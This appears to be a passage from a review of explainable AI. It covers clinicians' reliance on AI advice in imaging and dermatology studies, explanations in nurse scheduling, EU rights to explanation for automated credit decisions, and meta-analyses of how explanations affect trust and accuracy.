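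### Annotations on brain scans

In October 2026, Yesil (2026) reported more encouraging results from a trial in *The Lancet Digital Health*, in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*. The trial appears to be the one that Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) summarised in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*. Fifty radiologists and 75 less specialised doctors and trainees looked for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head scans. They read every scan in three separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's verdict, and with both the verdict and annotations on the scan. The AI was right in 80% of cases.

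The odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high with correct, annotated advice as without AI. A reader who would get 80% of cases right alone would get about 88% right with this advice. But this figure includes the benefit of the advice itself, not just the annotations, and it excludes cases in which the AI was wrong. More relevantly, Gaube and colleagues found that annotated advice reduced underreliance and improved performance, particularly in difficult cases with bleeding.

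These results conflict less with Jabbour and colleagues' than they seem to, because the odds ratio concerns good advice, while the heatmaps in Jabbour and colleagues' study failed to protect clinicians from bad advice. When the AI in that study was accurate, clinicians who saw heatmaps also gained slightly more than those who didn't.

The two kinds of explanation also gave readers different information. An annotation marks where the AI reports blood, so a radiologist can check that spot for blood. A heatmap over the spine shows that the model relied on the wrong part of the image, but it doesn't show whether the patient has pneumonia. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when they let people verify the answer. The comparison also suggests a limit to annotations, since an AI that misses a bleed won't mark it.

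Gaube and colleagues conclude that underreliance does more harm than overreliance. That conclusion depends partly on how often the AI is right. If it gives 40 right verdicts and 10 wrong ones, a reader who rejects 10% of the right ones and accepts 30% of the wrong ones makes four mistakes from underreliance and three from overreliance. If the AI were right only half the time, the same habits would produce three times as many mistakes from overreliance as from underreliance. Still, *Calibrating Reliance*, which tested over 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, also found that ignoring correct advice was the more common problem. In that study, AI advice raised average accuracy by only two percentage points.

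Other studies of medical images found smaller benefits from explanations, or none. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw heatmaps, but the additional gain with heatmaps was not statistically significant. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports on an earlier chest X-ray study, led by Gaube, in which internal medicine and emergency physicians improved significantly when they saw annotations, but radiologists improved only slightly.

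Averages can also hide differences between professionals. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked ten sonographers to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. Seeing the AI's estimates cut their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. But when the sonographers also saw explanations, some did worse than with the estimates alone. A hospital with only a few sonographers could not assume that its own staff would benefit from explanations.

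### How far expertise protects

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares professionals with lay people, which can show whether expertise protects people from persuasive explanations. Both groups saw an AI's prediction about photographs of skin, with one of four displays. One display gave only the AI's confidence, and the other three each added one of these: a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from the language model GPT-4V.

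The 623 lay people had to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from a harmless mole. Each judged 12 images, of which the AI got ten right. Advice changed their accuracy by the following number of percentage points:

| Display | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

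The displays that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Written explanations gave the highest overall accuracy because the AI was usually right. Compared with confidence alone, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. By these figures, they would raise average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. Average accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but missing a melanoma is much worse than sending someone to a doctor about a harmless mole.

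The 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the skin condition themselves. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, and AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their own expertise and were resilient to the AI's errors.

The evidence for resilience to wrong AI advice is weak. A group that gets 11.5% of cases right can lose at most 11.5 percentage points, even if everyone copies every error. Each physician saw only two or three wrong AI diagnoses, so bad advice could have overturned a few dozen correct answers at most. Some physicians may also have replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one, which would not change their accuracy.

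Xu and colleagues also gave the same task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did. This comparison is fairer, but one of its measures has the same weakness, because it counts people as deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of getting each case right would have about a 78% chance of missing both of two cases that the AI got wrong, and could easily be counted as deferential. So the study gives some support to the idea that expertise protects people, but can't show how much.

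HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that clinicians did best with the AI's prediction alone. Their average accuracy was highest with that display, 8.1 points higher than with written explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .268). With written explanations, however, physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without AI.

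### Who looks first

The same experiment tested whether professionals should form an opinion before they see the AI's. Final accuracy was about the same in either order. However, seeing the AI's advice first increased the share of people who were right only when the AI was right, by 19 percentage points among physicians with written explanations. The preprint calls this "clear evidence" for having clinicians commit to a diagnosis first. The abstract of the version published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, which Stanford University lists, says only that showing the AI's diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias".

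In the heart-sound trial, physicians who formed their own view before seeing the AI's answer got 52% right in the final block, when the AI was always wrong, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* nevertheless describes a proposal for radiologists to read each scan unaided and record their impression before consulting the AI. Such a record would at least let a hospital see how often the AI changed a doctor's mind, and whether it did so for the better.

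### Validation or explanation

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) appeared five years before the skin study, which Marzyeh Ghassemi also co-wrote. It argues that the explanation methods then available were unlikely to achieve the goals of earning health workers' trust, making decisions transparent and reducing bias when used for decisions about individual patients. A heatmap may highlight part of a lung without showing whether the model responded to a sign of pneumonia, the outline of the heart or a texture left by the scanner. The doctor has to guess, and may assume that the model had a sensible reason. The paper favours thorough validation instead, meaning tests of how well the system performs on patients at the hospital that developed it and elsewhere, and advises against requiring explanations.

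Babic and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, also oppose such a requirement. They argue that in practice it would mean adding a second model to explain the first one after the fact. They call what readers get from this "ersatz understanding", a false impression of understanding the system better (quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*). The recommendations in both papers are close to computational reliabilism in practice, since doctors would rely on a system's tested record.

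Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, published two years later, supports the critics. American regulators had hoped that clinicians could use explanations to spot a model's faulty reasoning, but the heatmaps in the experiment did little to protect clinicians from it. Jabbour therefore called for careful validation to find biased behaviour before hospitals use a model.

But validation can miss the same bias. Suppose a model is right for 90% of patients under 80 and 50% of older ones, and a tenth of the test patients are 80 or over. Its overall accuracy is 86%, and developers won't find the problem unless they check the older patients separately. A heatmap that highlights bones would give them a good reason to check. Developers also have time to compare hundreds of heatmaps, whereas a doctor sees one at a time. The case against using explanations for individual patients therefore doesn't apply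 to developers who use them to decide what to test.

One reply to Ghassemi and colleagues is to build better explanations. Chanda and colleagues (2023), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, agree that most methods give explanations that are hard to interpret. Their system explains its diagnoses in dermatologists' own terms and shows where on the lesion the explanations apply. Compared with a conventional AI, it significantly raised clinicians' trust and their confidence in their diagnoses, but not their accuracy. By itself, this result warns that explanations can increase trust without improving diagnosis. However, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), a follow-up with 76 participants, reports that participants were more accurate with explanations than with the AI's predictions alone (p = .013).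 The size of the gain had no clear relation to their experience.

This is good evidence against the claim that explanations cannot help with individual patients, at least for one diagnosis and a carefully designed system. Validation is still needed, because only the second study showed that the extra trust came with better diagnoses.

Another reply is that the most accurate system may not produce the best decisions. Suppose an opaque system is right 95% of the time, but doctors follow only 70% of its correct outputs, while a more interpretable system is right 90% of the time and doctors follow 90% of its correct outputs. If doctors correct half of the wrong outputs from either system, their final accuracy is 69% with the opaque system and 86% with the interpretable one. These figures are invented, but the studies of underreliance show that the problem is real. The reply also extends the critics'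 own method, since a hospital would have to validate doctors and the system together.

Neither side has much solid evidence. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* judged only eight (15.7%) of the studies it covered to be at low risk of bias. The physicians in the heart-sound trial rarely noticed that their AI had deteriorated, so a hospital would be unwise to stop testing a system once it is in use.

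### Explanations for nurse schedules

In nurse scheduling, a mistaken decision may be hard to recognise. A ward manager has to cover every shift, follow rules on working hours and take account of what colleagues want. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues built a system that suggests changes to a draft schedule (*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, 2026). They tried it with 16 people at a hospital, 12 of whom were ward managers or their assistants. Each person saw one set of six suggestions with explanations and one without. The explanations were short phrases such as "reduction of overstaffing".

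Across the study's questionnaires, trust in the system correlated strongly with how explainable people found it (r = .71). Yet adding explanations changed almost nothing:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence in the decision, from 1 to 7 | 5.69 | 5.75 |

Ratings of trust and explainability did not differ significantly between the two versions either. The correlation between these ratings is compatible with this, because someone who likes a system may rate it highly on everything. Practical usability correlated with trust almost as strongly (r = .67). The experiment provided no evidence that spending money on explanations would raise trust, though a manager who saw only the correlations might expect it to. With 16 participants, however, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

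The researchers also tracked where people looked. With explanations, the typical share of viewing time spent on the suggestions rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, while the share spent on the schedule fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Rollwagen and colleagues think the explanations replaced independent checking and reassured people much as placebic explanations do. That is possible, but explanations also made the suggestions longer to read, which would increase their share of viewing time even if people checked the schedule just as carefully. People still looked at the schedule for an average of 104 seconds, compared with 124 seconds without explanations. Since nobody had established which suggestions were good, the study can't show whether less checking led to worse decisions.

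In interviews, eleven people said the explanations were meaningful and useful, but three had not noticed them, a problem that the averages could not show. An explanation can't affect a decision if the user never sees it, so improving the layout might matter more than improving the reasons given.

In another part of the study, the system forecast how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent, with a shaded band showing how uncertain each forecast was. Many participants thought uncertainty was greatest where the band was highest, rather than where it was widest. A note on how to read the band did not solve the problem. Average confidence fell from 5.00 to 3.94 when the band was present. One participant had a more basic objection and asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty??" Another suggested planning for spare staff on days when absences were hard to predict.

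Participants also described duties that an explanation cannot take over. One said, "Of course, a human always has to double-check. Especially in nursing." Another said a person should look at the plan again because colleagues have many wishes. The explanation "reduction of overstaffing" may be accurate, but the manager could still have good reason to reject the change if the nurse had asked for that shift. A low acceptance rate would then reflect the manager's knowledge of facts missing from the system.

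### What professionals ask for and what they do

For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues asked clinicians in intensive care and emergency medicine what they would want from an AI system. The clinicians wanted to know which features of a patient's condition lay behind an output, so that they could compare them with their own assessment. They also wanted to know how certain the system was and where it might fail. Feature attributions are meant to meet the first request, but knowing where a system fails requires test results, so the clinicians' requests support both sides of the dispute over validation. Clinicians also saw explanations as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues, which experiments on accuracy usually don't measure.

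The explanations people ask for may not be the ones that affect their decisions. Nicolson and colleagues cite research by Nagendran and colleagues in which doctors' ratings of an explanation's usefulness did not correspond to how much it influenced them. Interviews are therefore better for learning about professionals' duties and frustrations than for choosing between explanations.

Technical training doesn't guarantee that people read explanations correctly either. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use explanation tools, including SHAP, on a dataset with planted faults, then surveyed 197 more. The data scientists often trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Some assumed the model was sound because there was a chart, or invented a story to explain a suspicious pattern. If people who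 build models make these mistakes, a short tutorial is unlikely to teach doctors to read explanations correctly. The study also gives reason to doubt that developers will use heatmaps to find faults, unless they learn to treat an odd pattern as a reason for further tests.

Observation can show how professionals fit a system into their work over time. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied three radiology departments in an American hospital. One used AI to look for breast cancer, one to look for lung cancer and one to estimate the age of children's bones. The tools gave no reasons for their results, and when a result differed from a radiologist's own judgment, the radiologist became less certain. Only the lung radiologists regularly used the AI's results in their final judgments. Unlike radiologists in the other two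 departments, they questioned each result, compared it with what they saw on the scan and tried to work out what could explain any difference.

So some professionals can make good use of an AI that doesn't explain itself, if they can investigate its answer. Investigating takes time that not every department has. The three departments also differed in their tasks and tools, so we can't tell from the study whether questioning the AI would have worked as well in the other two.

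Even a clear explanation helps little if the system interrupts too often. Del Gaizo and colleagues (2026) studied an AI that looks for brain bleeds in teleradiology, where radiologists read scans remotely. They conclude that few false alarms, interpretable results, speed and a good fit with the workflow all matter. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show bleeding, and the AI flags 95% of these and 10% of the rest. It will raise about 143 alarms, of which 95 are false. An annotation could help the radiologist dismiss each false alarm quickly, but a more specific AI would raise fewer of them. If an alert arrives after the radiologist has finished the report, they have to reopen the case to use it.

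Reader studies, in which doctors look at a set of images for research, mostly leave out such pressures. Even there, annotations may not save time, since correct annotated advice in the brain-scan trial shortened reading by an average of only 1.8 seconds, which was not statistically significant. A doctor with a queue of scans might skip the annotation or accept it without looking closely, so the trial's results may not apply to a busy night shift.

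A simulation can reproduce some of the real setting without risk to patients. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes one in which physicians assessed six cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They examined a mannequin and reviewed the patient's data, and an experimenter playing a nurse asked them for a prescription. The researchers could present unsafe AI recommendations as well as safe ones, which would be unethical with real patients. Such a simulation can test whether doctors use an explanation while someone is waiting for their answer, though the doctors still know that nobody will be harmed.

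Simulations don't reproduce the legal consequences of a decision. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with an AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who knows this may follow the AI despite good reasons to override it. An explanation might help by giving the doctor a specific objection to write in the patient's record, such as that a heatmap highlights bones instead of lungs. But an explanation could also make a doctor who overrides correct advice look worse in court. Because doctors may agree with the AI out of fear of being sued, a high rate of agreement may not show that they trust it.

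## People subject to AI decisions: the duty to explain and the ability to contest

A loan officer can decide how much to rely on a credit score, but the applicant can't. If the officer refuses a van loan because of the score, the applicant can accept the refusal, pay off some debt and apply again, or argue that the bank made a mistake. The applicant needs an explanation to work out which of these makes sense.

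The explanation also comes from the party whose decision the person may want to contest. A hospital and its radiologists both want the right diagnosis, but a bank that has refused a loan may prefer that the applicant not challenge the refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that decision makers often have little incentive to hand over evidence that people could use against them, which is a good reason for the law to require explanations in these cases.

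### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in court papers as CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Yet CK's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) because it had neither given CK "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the assessment nor properly explained why it couldn't. In February 2022, the Vienna court that had to enforce the decision asked the EU's highest court what counts as meaningful information. The EU court answered on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

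According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must explain to the person what data about them it used and how. It must describe the principles "actually applied", which on a natural reading requires a faithful explanation. The explanation must also enable the person to challenge the decision. Sending the algorithm isn't enough, because an algorithm is not a concise and intelligible explanation.

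The Court also suggested that a company could tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. A company can check such a statement by changing the data and running the model again, so it doesn't need an approximation like LIME. But a decision usually has many true counterfactuals. Suppose the van buyer would have got the loan with €4,000 less debt, or with one missed payment instead of two. If the bank mentions only the debt, its explanation is true, but the buyer won't learn that disputing a single missed payment could be enough to get the loan.

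Dun & Bradstreet could not withhold everything as a trade secret. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or the data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. The Court also rejected national rules that generally deny access whenever access would reveal a trade secret.

Before this judgment, scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation. The phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in Recital 71, part of the law's introduction. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the right now has content. Few people will spend years in court over a €10 contract, though, so the right's value depends largely on companies complying without being sued.

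### Which right applies

EU law now provides for explanations in three places.

| Law | When a person can ask for an explanation | What it must cover |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | A fully automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects | The logic involved, and the significance and expected consequences of the processing |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data | The logic and risks of the processing, and its significance and effects on the decision |
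| AI Act, Article 86 | An organisation bases a decision on a listed high-risk AI system, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights | The AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

The GDPR has applied since 2018. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) reports that the new Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026. The directive lets consumers ask for human intervention, give their own view and request a review of the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act was originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the main requirements for high-risk systems, so companies may dispute whether anyone can use Article 86 yet.

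The Court has interpreted the GDPR's condition broadly. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that a score can itself be the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Applicants therefore have a right to an explanation under the GDPR if the loan officer follows every score, but may not if the officer weighs the whole file, and they can't easily tell which the officer did.

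The Consumer Credit Directive protects people who borrow for purposes outside their trade or business, so it probably doesn't cover the buyer of a delivery van. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) argues that Article 86 doesn't apply to credit scoring, because it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right to an explanation. That is convincing for ordinary consumer loans, but if neither the directive nor the GDPR covers the van buyer, Article 86 might still apply.

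### Explanations that satisfy only the wording

Górski thinks technical explanations often create a "regulatory fiction", in which a company complies on paper without helping anyone. For example, a bank might tell a loan applicant that being 55 contributed 40% towards the refusal. The applicant would still not know why age should matter to repayment, whether the bank may take it into account, or what to do next.

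An explanation of the whole model can mislead people about their own case. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court held that a company had to disclose only the weights its system gave to factors across all cases. Górski points out that a model might give income half the weight in general while credit history decides a particular case. Accurate general weights would then give the applicant a false idea of why they were refused. The Amsterdam ruling is hard to reconcile with the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment, under which people must be able to understand how the company used their own data.

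Even lawyers have trouble with technical explanations. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several explanations of a credit decision. The experts found them weak both for understanding the decision and for exercising legal rights. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber reviewed the research meant to connect explainable AI with the law and, according to SmarterArticles, found in 2026 that most of it fails to do so. Their finding is about academic papers, so we can't infer from it how useful the letters banks send are.

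Górski wants companies to justify their decisions as well as explain them. A judge justifies a ruling by setting out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, not by describing the brain activity behind it. A Polish court that consults an expert can't justify its ruling just by saying that the expert decided the case, and Górski thinks a bank shouldn't be able to justify a decision just by pointing to a credit score. Kolářová and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, likewise argue that people need to know why a system is justified in doing what it does.

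The bank might justify its decision to the van buyer by saying that it doesn't lend when it estimates the risk of default at over 20%, that the buyer has heavy debts and two missed payments, and that borrowers with similar records have often defaulted. The buyer could reply to each point, for instance by explaining that the missed payments fell during a month in hospital, but would have much less to argue with in a list of SHAP values.

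A justification can hide the real reason for a decision. If the buyer's postcode had pushed the score over the limit, the bank could still write a respectable letter about missed payments. A judge's stated reasons may not be the real ones either, but a higher court can decide whether they are good enough in law. Banks are mostly free to turn down borrowers, so their letters often don't have to meet such a standard. An applicant who suspects discrimination also needs to know what influenced the decision, not what might have justified it. Górski's proposal can meet this objection, because he reads the right as covering both the technical explanation and the legal justification. On that reading, the bank's letter should cite only factors that affected the score.

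*An Uninterpretable Right* is more pessimistic. It describes rights to explanation as reassuring but misleading, because legal explanations presuppose understandable causes and good reasons, which most machine learning systems can't provide. That may be true of the model, but the bank owes the explanation, and it can give reasons for using the model. It can show how well the score has predicted default among people like the applicant and explain why it considers each kind of data relevant. If it can't, the applicant can fairly object to the bank's choice of model.

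### Advice for next time or grounds for a challenge

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish recourse from contestability. Recourse means accepting a loan refusal as correct and showing the applicant how to become someone who would get the loan and repay it. Contestability is about finding evidence to overturn the refusal, which may have been wrong.

The counterfactual information the Court suggested is better suited to recourse, since it doesn't show that a decision was wrong. If the refusal was right, the advice to pay off €4,000 of debt is useful. But if the missed payments belong to someone else with the same name, the buyer would spend €4,000 to make up for the bank's mistake.

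Freiesleben and colleagues recommend helping people contest decisions by telling them what personal information was used and how much equally good models disagree about their case. They also recommend what-if access, which lets people try the model with different inputs. The buyer could remove the missed payments, see the estimated risk fall from 31% to, say, 17%, and know that correcting the record would reverse the refusal. The buyer needs no knowledge of machine learning to do this. What-if access also makes it harder for a bank to mention only the counterfactual that suits it, since the buyer can look for others.

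Banks could reasonably worry that this would teach applicants which figures to misreport, and that a competitor who ran enough queries could copy the model. Freiesleben and colleagues propose access to only a limited set of relevant inputs, which would reduce both risks. They also argue that people in the EU already have legal rights to some of this evidence.

What-if access can't help with facts that the model has no field for, such as the month in hospital. For those, the buyer needs a person who will listen and can change the decision. The right to human review is only useful if the reviewer is willing to overrule the score, and the experiments on overreliance give some reason to doubt that reviewers will be. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which Górski also discusses, automated risk assessments contributed to discrimination against families, and officials accepted them because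 the "computer said so".

It may also be too late to arrange a proper challenge once a decision has gone wrong. *Enabling contestation*, a dissertation on AI in courts, recommends technical and organisational measures during development, partly because trade secrets and security concerns can otherwise block an explanation. A bank has to plan ahead too, because if it doesn't keep the data and the model version it used, nobody can later check what the score would have been with the right data.

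### When explanations discourage appeals

Explanations can also make people less likely to contest a decision. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. The press release, ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, from November 2026, gives these averages on seven-point scales:

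| | No explanation | How the AI worked | How it reached the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 | 4.33 |

Explanations also raised cognitive trust (confidence that the process was reliable) from 2.82 to 4.22, and affective trust (emotional confidence in the process) from 2.72 to 3.60. These are large increases, but the release's headline somewhat overstates the result. If the scales ran from 1 to 7, people who received explanations were about neutral on trust and still leaned slightly towards appealing.

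The release presents the results as good news for courts, but their value to the people who lost depends on who stops appealing. Suppose 1,000 people lose their cases, 100 of them wrongly, and explanations cut the share who appeal from 60% to 45%. If the drop is the same for everyone, there are 135 fewer appeals against correct rulings, which saves a lot of time and money, but 15 people who should have appealed don't. A better explanation would discourage the 900 from appealing and leave the 100 at least as likely to appeal as before. We can't distinguish between these outcomes using only the average intention to appeal.

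The explanations may have discouraged people from appealing regardless of whether the ruling was right. Reading how the AI worked lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, nearly as much as reading how it had reached the recommendation, which lowered it by 0.93 points. A general description of the AI would be the same whether the ruling was right or wrong, so it can't help people tell whether their own ruling was a mistake. At most it gives them a reason to think mistakes are rare. Some of the effect may have come from getting any explanation at all, as with the placebic explanations in the nutrition app.

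The researchers found that feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. Courts should treat people with respect, so an explanation that does this has value even if it changes nobody's decision. But a respectful court can still get the case wrong. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia also found in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* that AI judges seemed fairer when their decisions were more interpretable. In their two experiments, however, people seemed to prefer human judges mainly because they expected a more accurate result and more thorough consideration. If so, they would probably want to know whether an explanation makes a wrong ruling easier to spot.

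Real litigants also have deadlines, legal costs and much more at stake than people imagining a lost case. Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of how AI-assisted processes in the UK justice system had affected the people whose cases went through them. A court that already used AI could begin to fill this gap by adding explanations to a random half of its rulings and counting successful appeals. In the example above, if every appeal against a wrong ruling succeeded, there would be 60 successful appeals without explanations. With explanations, there would still be 60 if they deterred only people with hopeless cases, but 45 if they deterred everyone equally.

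## Meta-analyses: what the pooled studies show

Many experiments on explanations had only 20 to 70 people in each group, too few to detect a modest effect, and their results often conflict. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies to estimate the average effect and how much it varies. Researchers have pooled studies of trust and, more often, studies of how well people perform with an AI's help.

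### How researchers pool results

Studies measure performance on different scales, so researchers first convert the results to a common one. They usually use the standardised mean difference (SMD), which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary:

SMD = (average with explanations − average without) / standard deviation

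Suppose loan officers judge 72% of applications correctly with explanations and 70% without, and their individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. The SMD is 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A small effect can still matter, since a bank with 100,000 applications a year would get 2,000 more decisions right.

The pooled effect is a weighted average of the studies' results. Because tasks and participants differ, researchers usually assume that the true effect also differs from study to study. They then give each study the weight

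1 / (v + τ²)

where v is the sampling variance of the study's result, which is larger in small studies, and τ² is the variance of the true effects. For example, a study of 400 people finds no effect (v = 0.01) and a study of 40 people finds an effect of 0.6 (v = 0.1). If the true effect is the same everywhere, τ² is zero and the pooled effect is 0.05. If τ² is 0.04, the weights are closer together and the pooled effect is 0.16. A few small studies can therefore have considerable influence.

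Heterogeneity is variation in the true effect between studies. Researchers often report it as I², the percentage of the variation in results beyond what chance would produce. When I² is high, the average effect can be misleading. An average of zero could mean that explanations do nothing, or that they help with half of the tasks and do equal harm on the other half.

### Explainability and trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, with an I² of 78%. At that correlation, differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in trust.

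Atf and Lewis call this correlation moderate in their abstract and weak in their results, where they count anything from 0.1 to 0.3 as weak. The label isn't very informative. If all 90 studies had been experiments in which half the participants saw explanations, a correlation of 0.20 would correspond to an SMD of about 0.4, close to a medium effect.

But Atf and Lewis did not restrict their analysis to experiments, so the correlation doesn't show that explanations cause trust. In the nurse-scheduling study, for example, ratings of explanations and trust were correlated, although adding explanations made no significant difference to trust. Pooling also can't correct the weaknesses of the trust questionnaires that most of the 90 studies used. The other 30 used methods such as interviews and observation, and it is unclear how Atf and Lewis got correlations from them.

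The correlation also varies a lot between studies. The τ² that Atf and Lewis report implies that the true correlation in a similar study could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.4. They conclude that explainability is only one source of trust, and mention Cech and Wagner's work with residents of a Vienna district on a tool that showed people their carbon footprints. Detailed accounts of the calculations had little effect on the residents' trust. They trusted the tool largely because they believed that researchers, not a for-profit company, had made it.

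### Accuracy with and without explanations

There is better evidence on accuracy, because researchers have pooled experiments that gave separate groups of people different kinds of help with the same task. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, found nine suitable articles. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, found 27, including some of the same ones. Both analyses cover classification tasks, in which each answer is right or wrong. The pooled SMDs, with 95% intervals, were:

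| People with AI advice and explanations, compared with | Schemmer and colleagues | Haag |
|---|---|---|
| People with no help | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| People with AI advice only | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

Comparing people who got AI advice with explanations to people who got no help mostly measures the value of the advice. Only the comparison with people who saw the same kind of advice without explanations isolates the effect of the explanations, which is very small. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, an SMD of 0.09 is a gain of about 1.4 points. A randomly chosen person with explanations would outscore a randomly chosen person without them about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations made no difference.

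The true gain may be smaller still. Haag rated each study's risk of bias by checking, for example, whether researchers had assigned people to groups properly and whether they had later excluded participants. The gain from explanations was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it was not statistically significant (interval −0.04 to 0.14). Only four studies had a high risk of bias, but excluding them lowered the overall estimate to 0.07, which was no longer significant (p = 0.06).

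Even a real gain of this size wouldn't show that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong. Suppose an AI is right in 75% of cases, and explanations make people follow it 3 percentage points more often whether it is right or wrong. By the formula for indiscriminate agreement, accuracy rises by (2 × 0.75 − 1) × 3, or 1.5 points. With a standard deviation of 15 points, that is an SMD of 0.10. So the whole pooled gain could come from people following usually correct AIs more often. To rule this out, a meta-analysis would have to pool the results for right and wrong advice separately.

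No type of explanation did reliably better than the others. The gain was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations. Only the gain for feature attributions was significant, but the three estimates did not differ significantly from one another (p = 0.49), so these results don't show that attributions work and the others don't. Haag looked specifically for these three types, so the results may not apply to rationales written by language models.

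Haag suggests that an explanation's usefulness depends on how well its form suits the task, an idea known as cognitive fit. A counterfactual might help someone explore how a loan decision could change but slow down someone who has to sort comments quickly. This is compatible with Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when they let people verify the answer, since the same type of explanation can allow verification in one task but not in another. But Haag did not rate the explanations for fit or verifiability, so no meta-analysis has yet properly tested either idea.

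The effect of explanations varied less in Haag's analysis than one might expect from the conflicting experiments. I² was 50%, and it fell to 15% when Haag removed five unusual results, while the pooled gain stayed at about 0.10. Although removing outliers tends to make the remaining results look more alike, this suggests that explanations had a similar, small effect in most experiments and a much larger or smaller one in a few.

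Schemmer and colleagues had less data and could not rule out large differences. Their prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of another study would probably fall, ran from −0.59 to 0.74. A company that added explanations to its system could therefore have seen considerable harm or benefit. They also counted a display of the AI's confidence as an explanation, whereas Haag counted advice with a confidence score as advice without an explanation. The two analyses therefore didn't make exactly the same comparison, although their averages are almost identical.

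### Are people and AI better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39) than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

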